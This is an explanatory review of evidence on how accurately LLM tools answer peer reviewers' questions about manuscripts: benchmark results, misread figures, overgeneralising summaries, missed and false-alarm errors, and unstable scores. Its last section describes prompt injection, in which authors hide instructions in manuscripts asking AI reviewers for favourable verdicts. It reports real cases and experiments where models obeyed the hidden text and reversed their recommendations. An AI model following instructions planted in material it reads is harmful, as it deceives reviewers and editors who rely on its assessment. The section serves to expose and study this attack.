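| What the model did | Whole paper | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an answerable question | 286 | 242 |
| Declined an answerable question | 97 | 141 |
| Declined an unanswerable question | 71 | 79 |
| Answered an unanswerable question | 41 | 33 |

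With the whole paper, the model answered 41 of the 112 questions that it should have declined, or more than a third. It declined 168 questions in total, but the authors had pointed to evidence in the paper for 97 of them. So when the model reported that the paper did not contain the answer, it was wrong more than half the time. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower, because authors sometimes highlighted passages that did not settle the question, but such a reply is still poor grounds for criticising the authors. The first row of the table counts attempts, so it does not measure how good the 286 answers were.

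The same model looks much better on QASPER, an older test in which people who worked in language technology read only a paper's abstract and then asked questions about the rest. The test mainly scores answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with a human reference answer. Qwen3.8-Max scored 0.615 when given the full text, about the same as human answers, which scored 0.609. People who agree on an answer seldom use the same words, so a score near 0.6 doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong.

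It did best on unanswerable questions, where it scored 0.92. The contrast with *PeerQA* probably comes from who asked the questions. Someone who has seen only an abstract tends to ask generic questions, such as which baselines were compared, and a model can fairly easily tell whether a paper mentions any. Reviewers who have studied a paper ask about details that it discusses but doesn't quite settle, so a model has plenty of related text to build an answer from.

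The questions in QASPER may be closer than those in PeerQA to what a reviewer would ask when querying a manuscript instead of reading it. If so, the answers are more likely to be accurate, but the reviewer is unlikely to think of the harder questions in PeerQA.

### Questions built from authors' rebuttals

Some newer datasets are similar to *PeerQA* but larger. *SciDQA* (Singh, Sarkar and Cohan, 2024) also takes its questions from machine-learning reviews, but uses the authors' rebuttals as reference answers. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive results. Its questions are based on whole exchanges between reviewers and authors, including criticisms that had no question mark. The test set has 2,787 questions on 200 computer-science papers from 2024, all checked by human annotators.

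LLM judges graded each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness and for completeness, and the researchers converted the grades to a 100-point scale. GPT-5, the strongest of 28 models, scored 69 for correctness and 67 for completeness when given each paper as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63 and 59. These scores are average grades, so GPT-5's 69 means its answers averaged about 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, not that 69% of them were right. The study's abstract also gives a much lower figure of 37%, which includes a penalty for wordiness.

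Chen and colleagues chose the two LLM judges whose preferences best matched those of human annotators. According to the published figures, these were GPT-5 and Gemini 3, so GPT-5 helped to grade its own answers, which is a reason for some caution about the scores. *ResearchQA* (2026), another benchmark for questions about papers, lists this as a known problem because LLM judges tend to overrate answers from their own model family. The judges ranked the models much as people did, but they agreed less well with people about individual pairs of answers.

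Models did better on questions about concepts and on clarifying a method than on explaining why an experiment came out as it did. Explaining results is closer to what a reviewer needs to evaluate a paper. In one published failure, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for the results of a comparison between the paper's method and two other safety techniques. It replied that the comparison was very limited and that the authors had not run comprehensive experiments, but the paper gives win rates for all of them. A reviewer who believed this answer could have asked for work that the authors had already done.

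Chen and colleagues also tested five retrieval systems, which scored between 17 and 30 on the combined measure of correctness and completeness. These systems used small models and often failed to find the right passage, so their scores show how badly a cheap document-chat tool can do but are a poor guide to commercial products built on stronger models.

These models are at least a year old, and current ones should score higher. Banerjee and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that the difficulty remains, since the best frontier model they tested scored only 0.70 out of 1. The two scales differ, so we cannot tell from these scores how much models have improved.

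### Figures and tables

Progress is much clearer on questions about figures. In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse tested models on FigQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures in biology papers. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed close to chance, while people did well. LLM Stats' *FigQA* page, which collects published scores, now lists Claude Mythos Preview at 89% correct, Claude Opus 4.6 at 78% and Grok-4.1 Thinking at 34%, so accuracy still depends heavily on the model.

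Scores on specialised charts have risen even faster. When *Chartography* appeared in the summer of 2026, the best model read 45% of its professional charts correctly. In Surge AI's later results, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 71.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 71%, so both still misread more than a quarter of the charts.

Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably correct its misreading of a chart. *Chartography* examined the models' reasoning and found that a model with more time often kept its original misreading and drew further conclusions from it instead of going back to the chart.

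*Format Matters* (2025) had 12 models check scientific claims against the same kind of evidence presented as tables and as charts, and the models did better with tables. Among the smaller models, skill with tables was also a poor predictor of skill with charts. A reviewer who has seen a tool read a few tables correctly therefore still knows little about how well it will read a chart, such as a survival curve.

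Models can also do worse when they receive a paper as page images instead of text. In Chen and colleagues' test, this change lowered GPT-5's combined score from 68 to 57 and Qwen3's from 56 to 20. Chatbots that supply both text and images should avoid the worst of this drop.

### Correct answers with wrong evidence

A reviewer usually wants the details to be correct as well as the main answer. If a tool correctly names the treatment that worked best but gives the wrong effect size, the reviewer may copy the wrong number into their review.

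*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 2,650 multiple-choice questions about scientific figures with several panels, mostly from biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. Many questions require the model to use one reading from a figure to find another. For example, it must find the group with the highest upper quartile on a sensory measure at six months, then read that group's median on a motor measure at twelve months. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, chose the right option 73% of the time.

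The researchers then used GPT-6 Astra to judge the explanations that the models gave for 251 of the questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 190 correctly. Sixteen of those answers contained a factual error about the figure, and eight more lacked complete support, which left 166 correct answers with accurate, fully supported explanations. Across the models, the share of correct answers with a factual error ranged from 8% for Gemini to 57% for Molmo2-8B, a small open model. InternVL3.5-38B, for instance, picked the right molecular state in one figure but reported a drop of about 10 percentage points where the figure showed 6.

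Most of the 15 models were small or medium-sized, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these errors. But multiple-choice tests such as FigQA score only the final choice, so they are likely to overstate how often a model reads the figure correctly.

Lu and colleagues also found that many errors came from looking at the wrong group or condition, not from misreading a value. When they told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and condition to look at, without giving the value, it read the right value 23 percentage points more often on a set of 57 questions. Enlarged sections of the image made little difference on their own, although some models improved most when given both the enlarged sections and the guidance on where to look. A reviewer could give similar guidance by naming the panel, group and time point in the question, but would have to look at the figure first.

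The gap between answering correctly and finding the supporting evidence is smaller for text, but it remains. On QASPER, Qwen3.8-Max matched people on the answers but scored 0.60 on picking out the supporting paragraphs, compared with 0.72 for people. *ResearchQA* partly addresses this with a mechanical check that a cited passage appears in the paper. The check catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that fail to support the claim.

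### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can claim more than the paper does without containing any false numbers. For example, a tool might turn "participants under 65 walked 24 metres farther" in the invented walking trial into "home walking programmes help younger people with heart failure". This extends a result about 96 people in one trial to younger people with heart failure in general.

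Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most summarized abstracts from leading journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles. The researchers looked for three types of broad conclusion: statements about a whole category of people or things with no quantity attached, results stated in the present tense, and recommendations for action. They checked whether the original text also contained such a conclusion.

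Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Given a simple request for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B included a broad conclusion in 89 of its 100 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65, DeepSeek in 46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40. Claude models were the most faithful overall, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

Adding the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the request made the summaries worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion across the models. The number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee could not explain the effect. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, helped, but most chatbots do not let users change it.

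Experts don't seem to broaden a paper's conclusions when they summarise it. Specialists' summaries of the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries.

Some of the changes that the study counts would mislead few reviewers. For example, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Other changes are more serious. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them. The study did not separate harmless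 changes from misleading ones, so its percentages overstate the rate of serious error.

An inflated summary may lead a reviewer to accept a conclusion that the data do not support, or to blame the authors for an overclaim that appears only in the summary. The risk should be smaller with a narrow question, such as a request for the sample size, because the answer leaves little room to generalise.

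The models in the study are from early 2025 or before. The more recent *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that LLMs rated scientific conclusions, including broad ones, more highly than either laypeople or experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred broad statements for reporting science while people disliked them. The paper suggests that models overgeneralise because they overrate the credibility of such statements. But it did not repeat the earlier test on summaries, so it cannot show whether newer models overgeneralise less.

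Asking a second model to check a summary for overstatement may not help much. In *ScholarStack*, Qwen3.8-Max received a paper and a claim, and had to label the claim as supported by the paper, overstated, only on the same topic, or unrelated. It labeled 37 of 80 claims correctly, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. This was a single run on a small sample, and the result does not show how many overstatements the model missed.

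### What the tests leave out

None of these tests uses the kind of document a reviewer has, an unpublished manuscript that may have serious flaws. In *PeerQA*, reviewers asked questions about the submitted version, but the authors marked the answers in the final version, by which time they could have added whatever the reviewers found missing. Chen and colleagues also used final versions, and removed questions that could not be answered from the paper. Manuscripts under review probably leave more questions unanswered, and the *PeerQA* results suggest that models handle such questions poorly.

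Published papers may also be easier for a model to answer questions about if it was trained on them. The papers in both tests are public, along with their reviews and the authors' replies, so they could be in a model's training data, while a confidential manuscript should not be.

Of the 200 papers in Chen and colleagues' test set, 84 were not accepted, but the reference answers come from the papers' authors, who had good reason to defend their work. If a paper's central claim is wrong, a tool can still score full marks by repeating the authors' defence of it, so testing whether a tool can find flaws requires a different design.

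The tests also treat each question separately. In a chat window, a reviewer asks follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, often in half a sentence. Baumgärtner and colleagues removed this dependence by rewriting each question to stand alone, and they split double questions in two. The scores therefore come from tidier questions than most people type, and they don't measure whether a tool corrects an earlier mistake or builds on it.

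Most of the questions about full papers concern computer science, and all of *PeerQA* is in English. It is hard to know how far the results apply to a clinical trial report or a history article.

### How errors add up

Even a small error rate becomes a problem when a reviewer asks many questions. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, and errors are independent, the probability that all n answers are correct is:

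P(all correct) = pⁿ

If a tool is 95% accurate, the probability that 20 answers are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, one of the 20 will be wrong, with nothing to show the reviewer which one.

| Accuracy per answer | All of 5 correct | All of 10 correct | All of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

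The 95% figure is only an illustration. Accuracy is probably higher when the best current models answer simple lookup questions, and lower for questions like those in *PeerQA*. A reviewer would need a tool that is right about 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance that all 20 answers are correct.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because several wrong answers can have the same cause. If the software scrambles a results table when it converts a manuscript, every answer that relies on the table may be wrong. Suppose that conversion works for nine papers in ten, and the tool answers 99% of questions correctly on those papers but only 59% on the tenth. Average accuracy is still 95%, and the chance that all 20 answers about a paper are correct is 74%, about twice what it would be if errors were independent. But about eight of the 20 answers about the tenth paper are wrong, and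 they may well be consistent with one another because they come from the same scrambled table.

One wrong answer can also lead to others in the same conversation. If the tool wrongly tells the reviewer that the walking trial's primary outcome never changed, both may rely on that mistake when the reviewer later asks whether the trial followed its protocol.

For the same reason, asking the question again is a weak check. A second answer from the same tool usually relies on the same converted text and the same model, so it can repeat the error. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave some models the same texts again, the models' tendency to overgeneralise did not change significantly. The table in the original PDF is therefore much stronger evidence of the walking trial's results than two matching answers.

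## Can a tool judge whether a paper is sound and new?

A tool could report every number in the walking trial correctly without helping the reviewer decide whether the trial is any good. A reader has to compare the abstract with the results table to see that the abstract claims too much. The reader also has to know that a trial of exercise for people with heart failure should report injuries to notice that those figures are missing. And a reader can't tell from the manuscript alone whether the programme is new, because that depends on earlier trials, including any that the authors overlooked.

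Most of the evidence on whether a tool can judge soundness and novelty comes from tests in which an AI system receives a paper and writes a full review. These tests may underrate a tool that answers narrow questions, since a review can leave out a flaw that the model would have recognised if asked about it. They may also overrate it, because many of the tested systems follow long instructions, work in several stages and run code to check calculations, whereas a reviewer may type one sentence into a chat window.

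### How AI reviews compare with human ones

The most impressive result for AI comes from King and Worthington, who set out to compare it with human reviewing at its best. They used 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

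Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the human reviewers' guidelines and once with custom instructions and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews of the same paper. It ranked the AI review higher in 87–100% of pairs, overall and in every area of reviewing, according to the summary on King's page for the study. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

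Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former editors of major journals also judged a sample of pairs without knowing which review was which, and preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. Their judgments are a useful check because an AI judge might simply prefer AI writing.

King and Worthington's study measures the quality of the advice in reviews, but giving advice is only part of a reviewer's job. RapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors revise and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, therefore reads the result as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, and argues that an accountable editor still has to decide what to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers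 improved after revision.

For a reviewer with a single question, the lower rate of incorrect claims is the most relevant finding because it concerns whether a model's statements about a manuscript are true. The rankings are less applicable, because a long report can rank highly for thoroughness and still miss the flaw that should get the paper rejected, and because Opus 4.8 ran at its maximum reasoning setting, which a reviewer's chat tool may not use.

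King and Worthington also describe two recent comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points of substance than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which ones came from AI. They scored the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The different measures may explain part of the conflict, since a review can be clear and constructive but raise fewer substantive points. Neither comparison measured how often a model correctly answers a single question about soundness.

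### The AAAI pilot and the value of a narrow question

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference produced its 22,977 AI reviews. In five stages, the system examined each paper's story (how it defines the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper. They contained no scores or recommendations.

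Authors, reviewers and chairs then rated individual AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. But respondents found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About half of the reviewers and chairs agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

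These ratings call for some caution because participants knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to respond. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the averages partly reflect who answered. Reviewers and chairs also tended to prefer the AI reviews, though less strongly than authors did.

The team's second test says more about querying. An LLM planted 783 errors in published papers, one at a time, and the researchers checked whether the system reported them. They compared a single general request for a review, the stage that focused on the relevant topic, and the finished review:

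| Topic of the planted error | One general request | Focused stage | Finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |

The focused stages found more errors than the general request on every topic, although the gain for correctness was small enough to be chance. For significance, the finished review left out some of the errors that the focused stage had found. A reviewer can therefore expect to find more errors by asking about one aspect of a paper than by asking what is wrong with it. The gain would probably be smaller in a plain chat, because the stages also had tools and could use one another's results.

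### How many errors do current models catch?

Several tests from 2026 use the same method with newer models and show that results depend heavily on the model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. Their simplest prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, which is close to what a busy reviewer might type. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. The spread was nearly the same on the machine-learning papers.

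Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. With a 978-line prompt that listed what to check, Gemini rose to 37% on astrophysics and 51% on machine learning, while GPT-5.5 barely improved on astrophysics but reached 81% on machine learning. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, was also tested. With the one-sentence prompt, it read the PDF and replied without running any checks. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts to test the papers' numbers, and its detection rate on astrophysics rose from 29% to 61%. So a reviewer can't assume that a tool that can check a calculation has done so.

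The best systems in two other tests did about equally well. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the planted errors from a single prompt, and 72% inside OpenAIReview, which works through a paper passage by passage. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, while Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30.

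Litvak ran the general models again and found no additional errors, but combining all the systems raised the total to 93. Asking a different model is therefore more useful than asking the same one again. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (a public record of the study plan made in advance) and about whether the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would have asked about both, because without those statements a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and kept the ones that worked.

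Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones scientists make. A small test on real errors suggests that the results for planted errors are at least roughly right. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. The model found more than half of the errors without any specialized system built around it. However, the errors were already public, so some of them may have been in its training data.

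None of the planted-error tests gave the altered papers to human reviewers, so they can't show whether 70% is better or worse than an expert would manage. Human reviewers also miss major errors, which King and Worthington list among the well-known problems of peer review. Human and AI reviews also raise different concerns. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with the official reviews of 70 machine-learning papers and found that both had commented on about seven paragraphs per paper. Human reviewers raised another nine concerns that no AI system did, and the AI systems raised about 15 that no human did.

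### False alarms

A tool that lists enough complaints will catch many errors, and the reviewer then has to work out which complaints are real. Litvak's best run of GPT-5.5 produced about 51 comments per paper, but Litvak did not check how many were correct.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false objections by running the systems on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, under 10% of the objections were clearly false. But across the frontier systems, 30% of objections to the mathematics were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Reviewers who can't follow a proof are the most tempted to ask a tool about it and the least able to spot a false objection.

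Newer models may be more accurate, but they also list more weaknesses. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A second model checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and contradicted 5%. At that rate, a typical list of 27 would include one or two weaknesses that the manuscript contradicts.

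Tools score worse under stricter standards, because an objection can be true and still not worth raising. On a benchmark from CMU, 58% of OpenAIReview's comments and 60% of those from Stanford's Agentic Reviewer counted as valid, compared with 95.5% for CMU's tool. The benchmark may favor CMU's tool because CMU built both, but that tool also made only about five comments per paper, while the others made 11 and 19. Reviewers may get a more reliable list by asking for only the few most serious problems.

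### Faulty reasoning

Some flaws lie in the step from the results to the conclusion, even though each sentence looks fine by itself. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviews change when a paper has such flaws. They altered 133 accepted papers on AI and language technology to make 391 versions in which the findings, conclusions and results no longer fitted together. One version changed a claim that a method beat certain baselines to a claim that it beat all existing models. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British spelling.

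A system that detected the faulty reasoning should have reviewed the flawed versions more negatively, commented more on their soundness or given them lower scores. No system's reviews differed significantly on any of these measures between the flawed versions and those with harmless changes. The measures could show such a difference, because a simulated reviewer who always mentioned the flaw produced a clear one.

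The models in this test, which included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. The test also measured the average change in the reviews, so it could miss a system that caught a flaw only occasionally. *ProReviewer* (2026) retested this by counting detections directly and still found low rates. A specially trained small model mentioned the flaw in 27% of 115 altered papers, and an existing review system running on a much larger Qwen model mentioned it in 21%. In some of the cases the small model missed, it had recorded the flaw in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

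GPT-5.5 did much better on a similar kind of error. With a single prompt, it caught 67% of the false claims that Nguyen and colleagues planted. The tests used different papers and edits, so the stronger model may explain only part of the gap.

The flaws left in the working notes are encouraging for someone asking a single question, because a direct question might have brought them out. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) reports that telling two open models to verify the manuscript, instead of just reviewing it, raised detection of planted errors from 12% to 22%. The models still missed nearly four errors in five, so better wording doesn't make up for a weak model.

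### Novelty and importance

There is much less evidence on whether a tool can recognise new or important work. Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues tested only for errors, and most of the other evidence is discouraging. In written feedback on the AAAI pilot, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The finished AAAI reviews also caught fewer planted errors about significance than about any other topic.

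In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, including its novelty. This shows what the AI systems tend to mention, and they would still answer a direct question about novelty, but the answer might be wrong. A model without web access has no information about work published after its training, and the manuscript's account of earlier research comes from authors who want their work to look new. Hum's warning against asking its chat about novelty seems justified.

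A tool with web search can look for earlier studies, which the reviewer can then open. With web access, King and Worthington's system made an average of 12 searches per review and invented no sources. That makes web search a promising way to find related work, but the result doesn't show that the system found the most closely related studies.

Importance may be easier to predict if it means later citations. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict citations and tested it on 1,000 papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the citation counts, compared with 0.49 for the original reviewers' ratings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The researchers had chosen the most-cited papers for this test, and the model's correlation fell to 0.61 on the full set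 of 2,365. They stress that citations measure attention, not rigour or novelty. An ordinary chatbot has no such training, so this result doesn't justify trusting its opinion of a paper's importance.

### Scores and verdicts

A reviewer may also ask the tool to score the paper or say whether to accept it. Researchers at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers (Voss, 2026, *56.5% Score Drift*). Two other OpenAI models did so for about a third.

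Even a model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores to only about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰), assuming the runs were independent. With every model, scores stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers. Other models can vary more. In *Style over Substance* (2026), repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

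Switching to a newer version of a model can change its ratings far more than rerunning the same version. Guo asked 20 models to rate the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, favoured 82% of the papers, while Opus 5.5, from September, favoured 12%. Human reviews favoured 31%. Telling both models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions widened the gap. Running either version again changed whether it favoured acceptance for only one paper.

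Repeatable scores may also carry little information about a paper's quality. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of the 24 papers a 2, so it would look very consistent but hardly separate good papers from bad. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also gave a 1 or 2 in 34 of 40 reviews of award-winning papers.

Human reviewers agree only weakly with each other, so matching them is a low bar. Across more than 36,000 ICLR 2027 submissions, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of just 0.20 with the average of the other two. When Guo asked models to place each paper in a percentile of all submissions, three of them agreed with pairs of human reviewers somewhat better than a third human did, although the difference could be due to chance. Models may therefore be reasonable at ranking papers even when their verdicts are arbitrary, but a reviewer who asks a chatbot about a single manuscript gets only the verdict.

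### Which questions are worth asking?

The evidence best supports questions that ask about one kind of problem and have answers the reviewer can check in the manuscript. For the walking trial, a reviewer could ask "Does any claim in the abstract go beyond the results table?" or "Do the numbers in the text match the tables?" A strong model has a fair chance of finding such a conflict, and the reviewer can confirm it by looking at both places. A reviewer can also reasonably ask for the three most serious problems with the statistical analysis, as long as they treat the answer as a list of things to investigate. The tool's objections to a proof or derivation need the most checking.

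To check for an omission, the reviewer should ask about the specific item, such as "How many participants dropped out because of an injury?" The tool then only has to look for that item, which a general review may overlook. The reviewer has to know what the paper should contain, and should search the manuscript before reporting that something is missing. To help judge novelty, a tool with web search can suggest the most similar earlier studies, which the reviewer then has to read.

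"Is this paper sound?" is a poor question, because a reassuring answer proves little. Suppose that a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper has one serious flaw. If p is that probability and d is the tool's detection rate, and the tool raises no false alarms, then:

P(flaw | tool finds nothing) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of being flawed. If a tool that catches 70% of flaws finds none, that chance falls to 23%. If the tool catches only 12%, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did after the one-sentence prompt, it falls to 47%. There is even less evidence that tools can judge whether a paper is new, and their answer to "Should I recommend acceptance?" may depend mostly on which version of the model the reviewer uses.

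## Can a manuscript be written to steer the answers?

Authors can also write a manuscript in a way that sways a chatbot's assessment of it. Some manuscripts have contained hidden instructions to an LLM, and experiments show that such text can reverse a model's recommendation. Rewording the visible text can raise a model's ratings too.

### Why a model may follow the author's instructions

When a reviewer asks a question, the tool usually sends the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, the reviewer's question and the manuscript. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research showing that many services simply join the three together. The model must infer from context which sentences are instructions and which are material to analyse. If it gets this wrong, it can follow an instruction written by the manuscript's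 authors as if the reviewer had typed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

A reviewer who has read the paper can check the answer against it. Suppose the walking trial contained a hidden instruction and the tool described the results as compelling. Anyone who had seen the results table, which shows a 6-metre effect with an interval that includes zero, would wonder why. A reviewer who has only asked questions has no view of their own to compare with the answer. As with other errors, asking the same tool again helps little.

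Steering can also weaken the protection of having several reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out that the same rewriting can raise scores across several models, whereas a trick that works on one human reviewer doesn't carry over to the others. Three reviewers who query a manuscript separately could therefore all get answers skewed in the same direction, and the editor would see three experts agree.

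### Hidden instructions in real papers

The first widely reported cases date from July 2025, when journalists found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted publicly before journal publication. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the authors came from 14 institutions. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) puts the number of preprints at 18. All were on arXiv, the largest preprint server.

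One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another told journalists that the instruction was a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules on AI. That defence is hard to accept when the hidden text asks for praise, since detecting LLM use does not require a favourable review. Lin regards hidden instructions as a new form of research misconduct. *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* reports that several authors withdrew their papers, some apologised, and several institutions opened investigations. Conferences had accepted some of the papers before anyone noticed the text.

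In October 2026, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal, published a paper by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China containing an instruction for AI reviewers to assess it favourably. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation. By 19 November, Taylor & Francis had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported. Neither the lead author nor the university replied to journalists' requests for comment.

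Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), summarising a report by the news site Retraction Watch, states that the authors confirmed to Taylor & Francis that they had added the instruction to a revised version of the manuscript. If so, a check that the journal ran only on the first submission would have missed it.

Arsel blamed authors who game the system, publishers who automate too much, and reviewers: "Reviewers are not reading the papers they are assigned." That may be true in general, but this case doesn't prove it. A hidden instruction has no effect unless a reviewer or editor gives the file to a model, and its presence in a published article doesn't show that anyone did. A reviewer could also have read every visible word and missed the instruction.

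Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates research errors and misconduct, searched for such instructions out of curiosity and found one in a preprint, though the journal version doesn't contain it. Brown reported the preprint on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on papers.

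The 20 or so known cases are very few compared with the millions of papers researchers write each year, but that count is a minimum. People found several of them by searching public documents for typical phrases, which misses unusual wording and confidential manuscripts. An author may also remove the instruction before publication, as may have happened with the paper Brown found.

### How much a hidden instruction can change

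The largest of the medical experiments is reported in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 180 papers on critical care and cardiology to four chatbots and asked each chatbot for an evaluation and a recommendation to accept or reject. They then repeated the request after adding hidden text that asked for the opposite recommendation. In a third round, they kept the hidden text but told the chatbots to ignore and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

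| Model | Recommendation reversed | Reversed despite the warning | Hidden text reported after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, the hidden text reversed 84.4% of the recommendations, and 76.8% when the request included the warning. DeepSeek often reported the hidden text but still followed it. Claude was the most resistant, and in 19 cases it detected the text without a warning and refused to review the paper.

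These averages mostly describe hidden text that argued for rejection, which no author would attempt. The text argued against each chatbot's initial recommendation, and that was acceptance in 643 of the 720 tests. In the 77 tests where the text argued for acceptance, it succeeded 58 times (75%), but only 31 times (40%) after the warning, so warnings may help more against the kind of instruction that authors use. That sample is small, and each chatbot reviewed each paper only once per round. Since the chatbots initially accepted about nine papers in ten, some of the rejected papers might have fared better on a second try even without hidden text.

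A smaller experiment is more informative for a reviewer who asks questions, because it measured whether models still noticed flaws. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) made versions of a urology manuscript with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. Three small models reviewed each version 30 times, with and without hidden text. When the request was neutral, none of the reviews recommended acceptance without the hidden text, and nearly all did with it.

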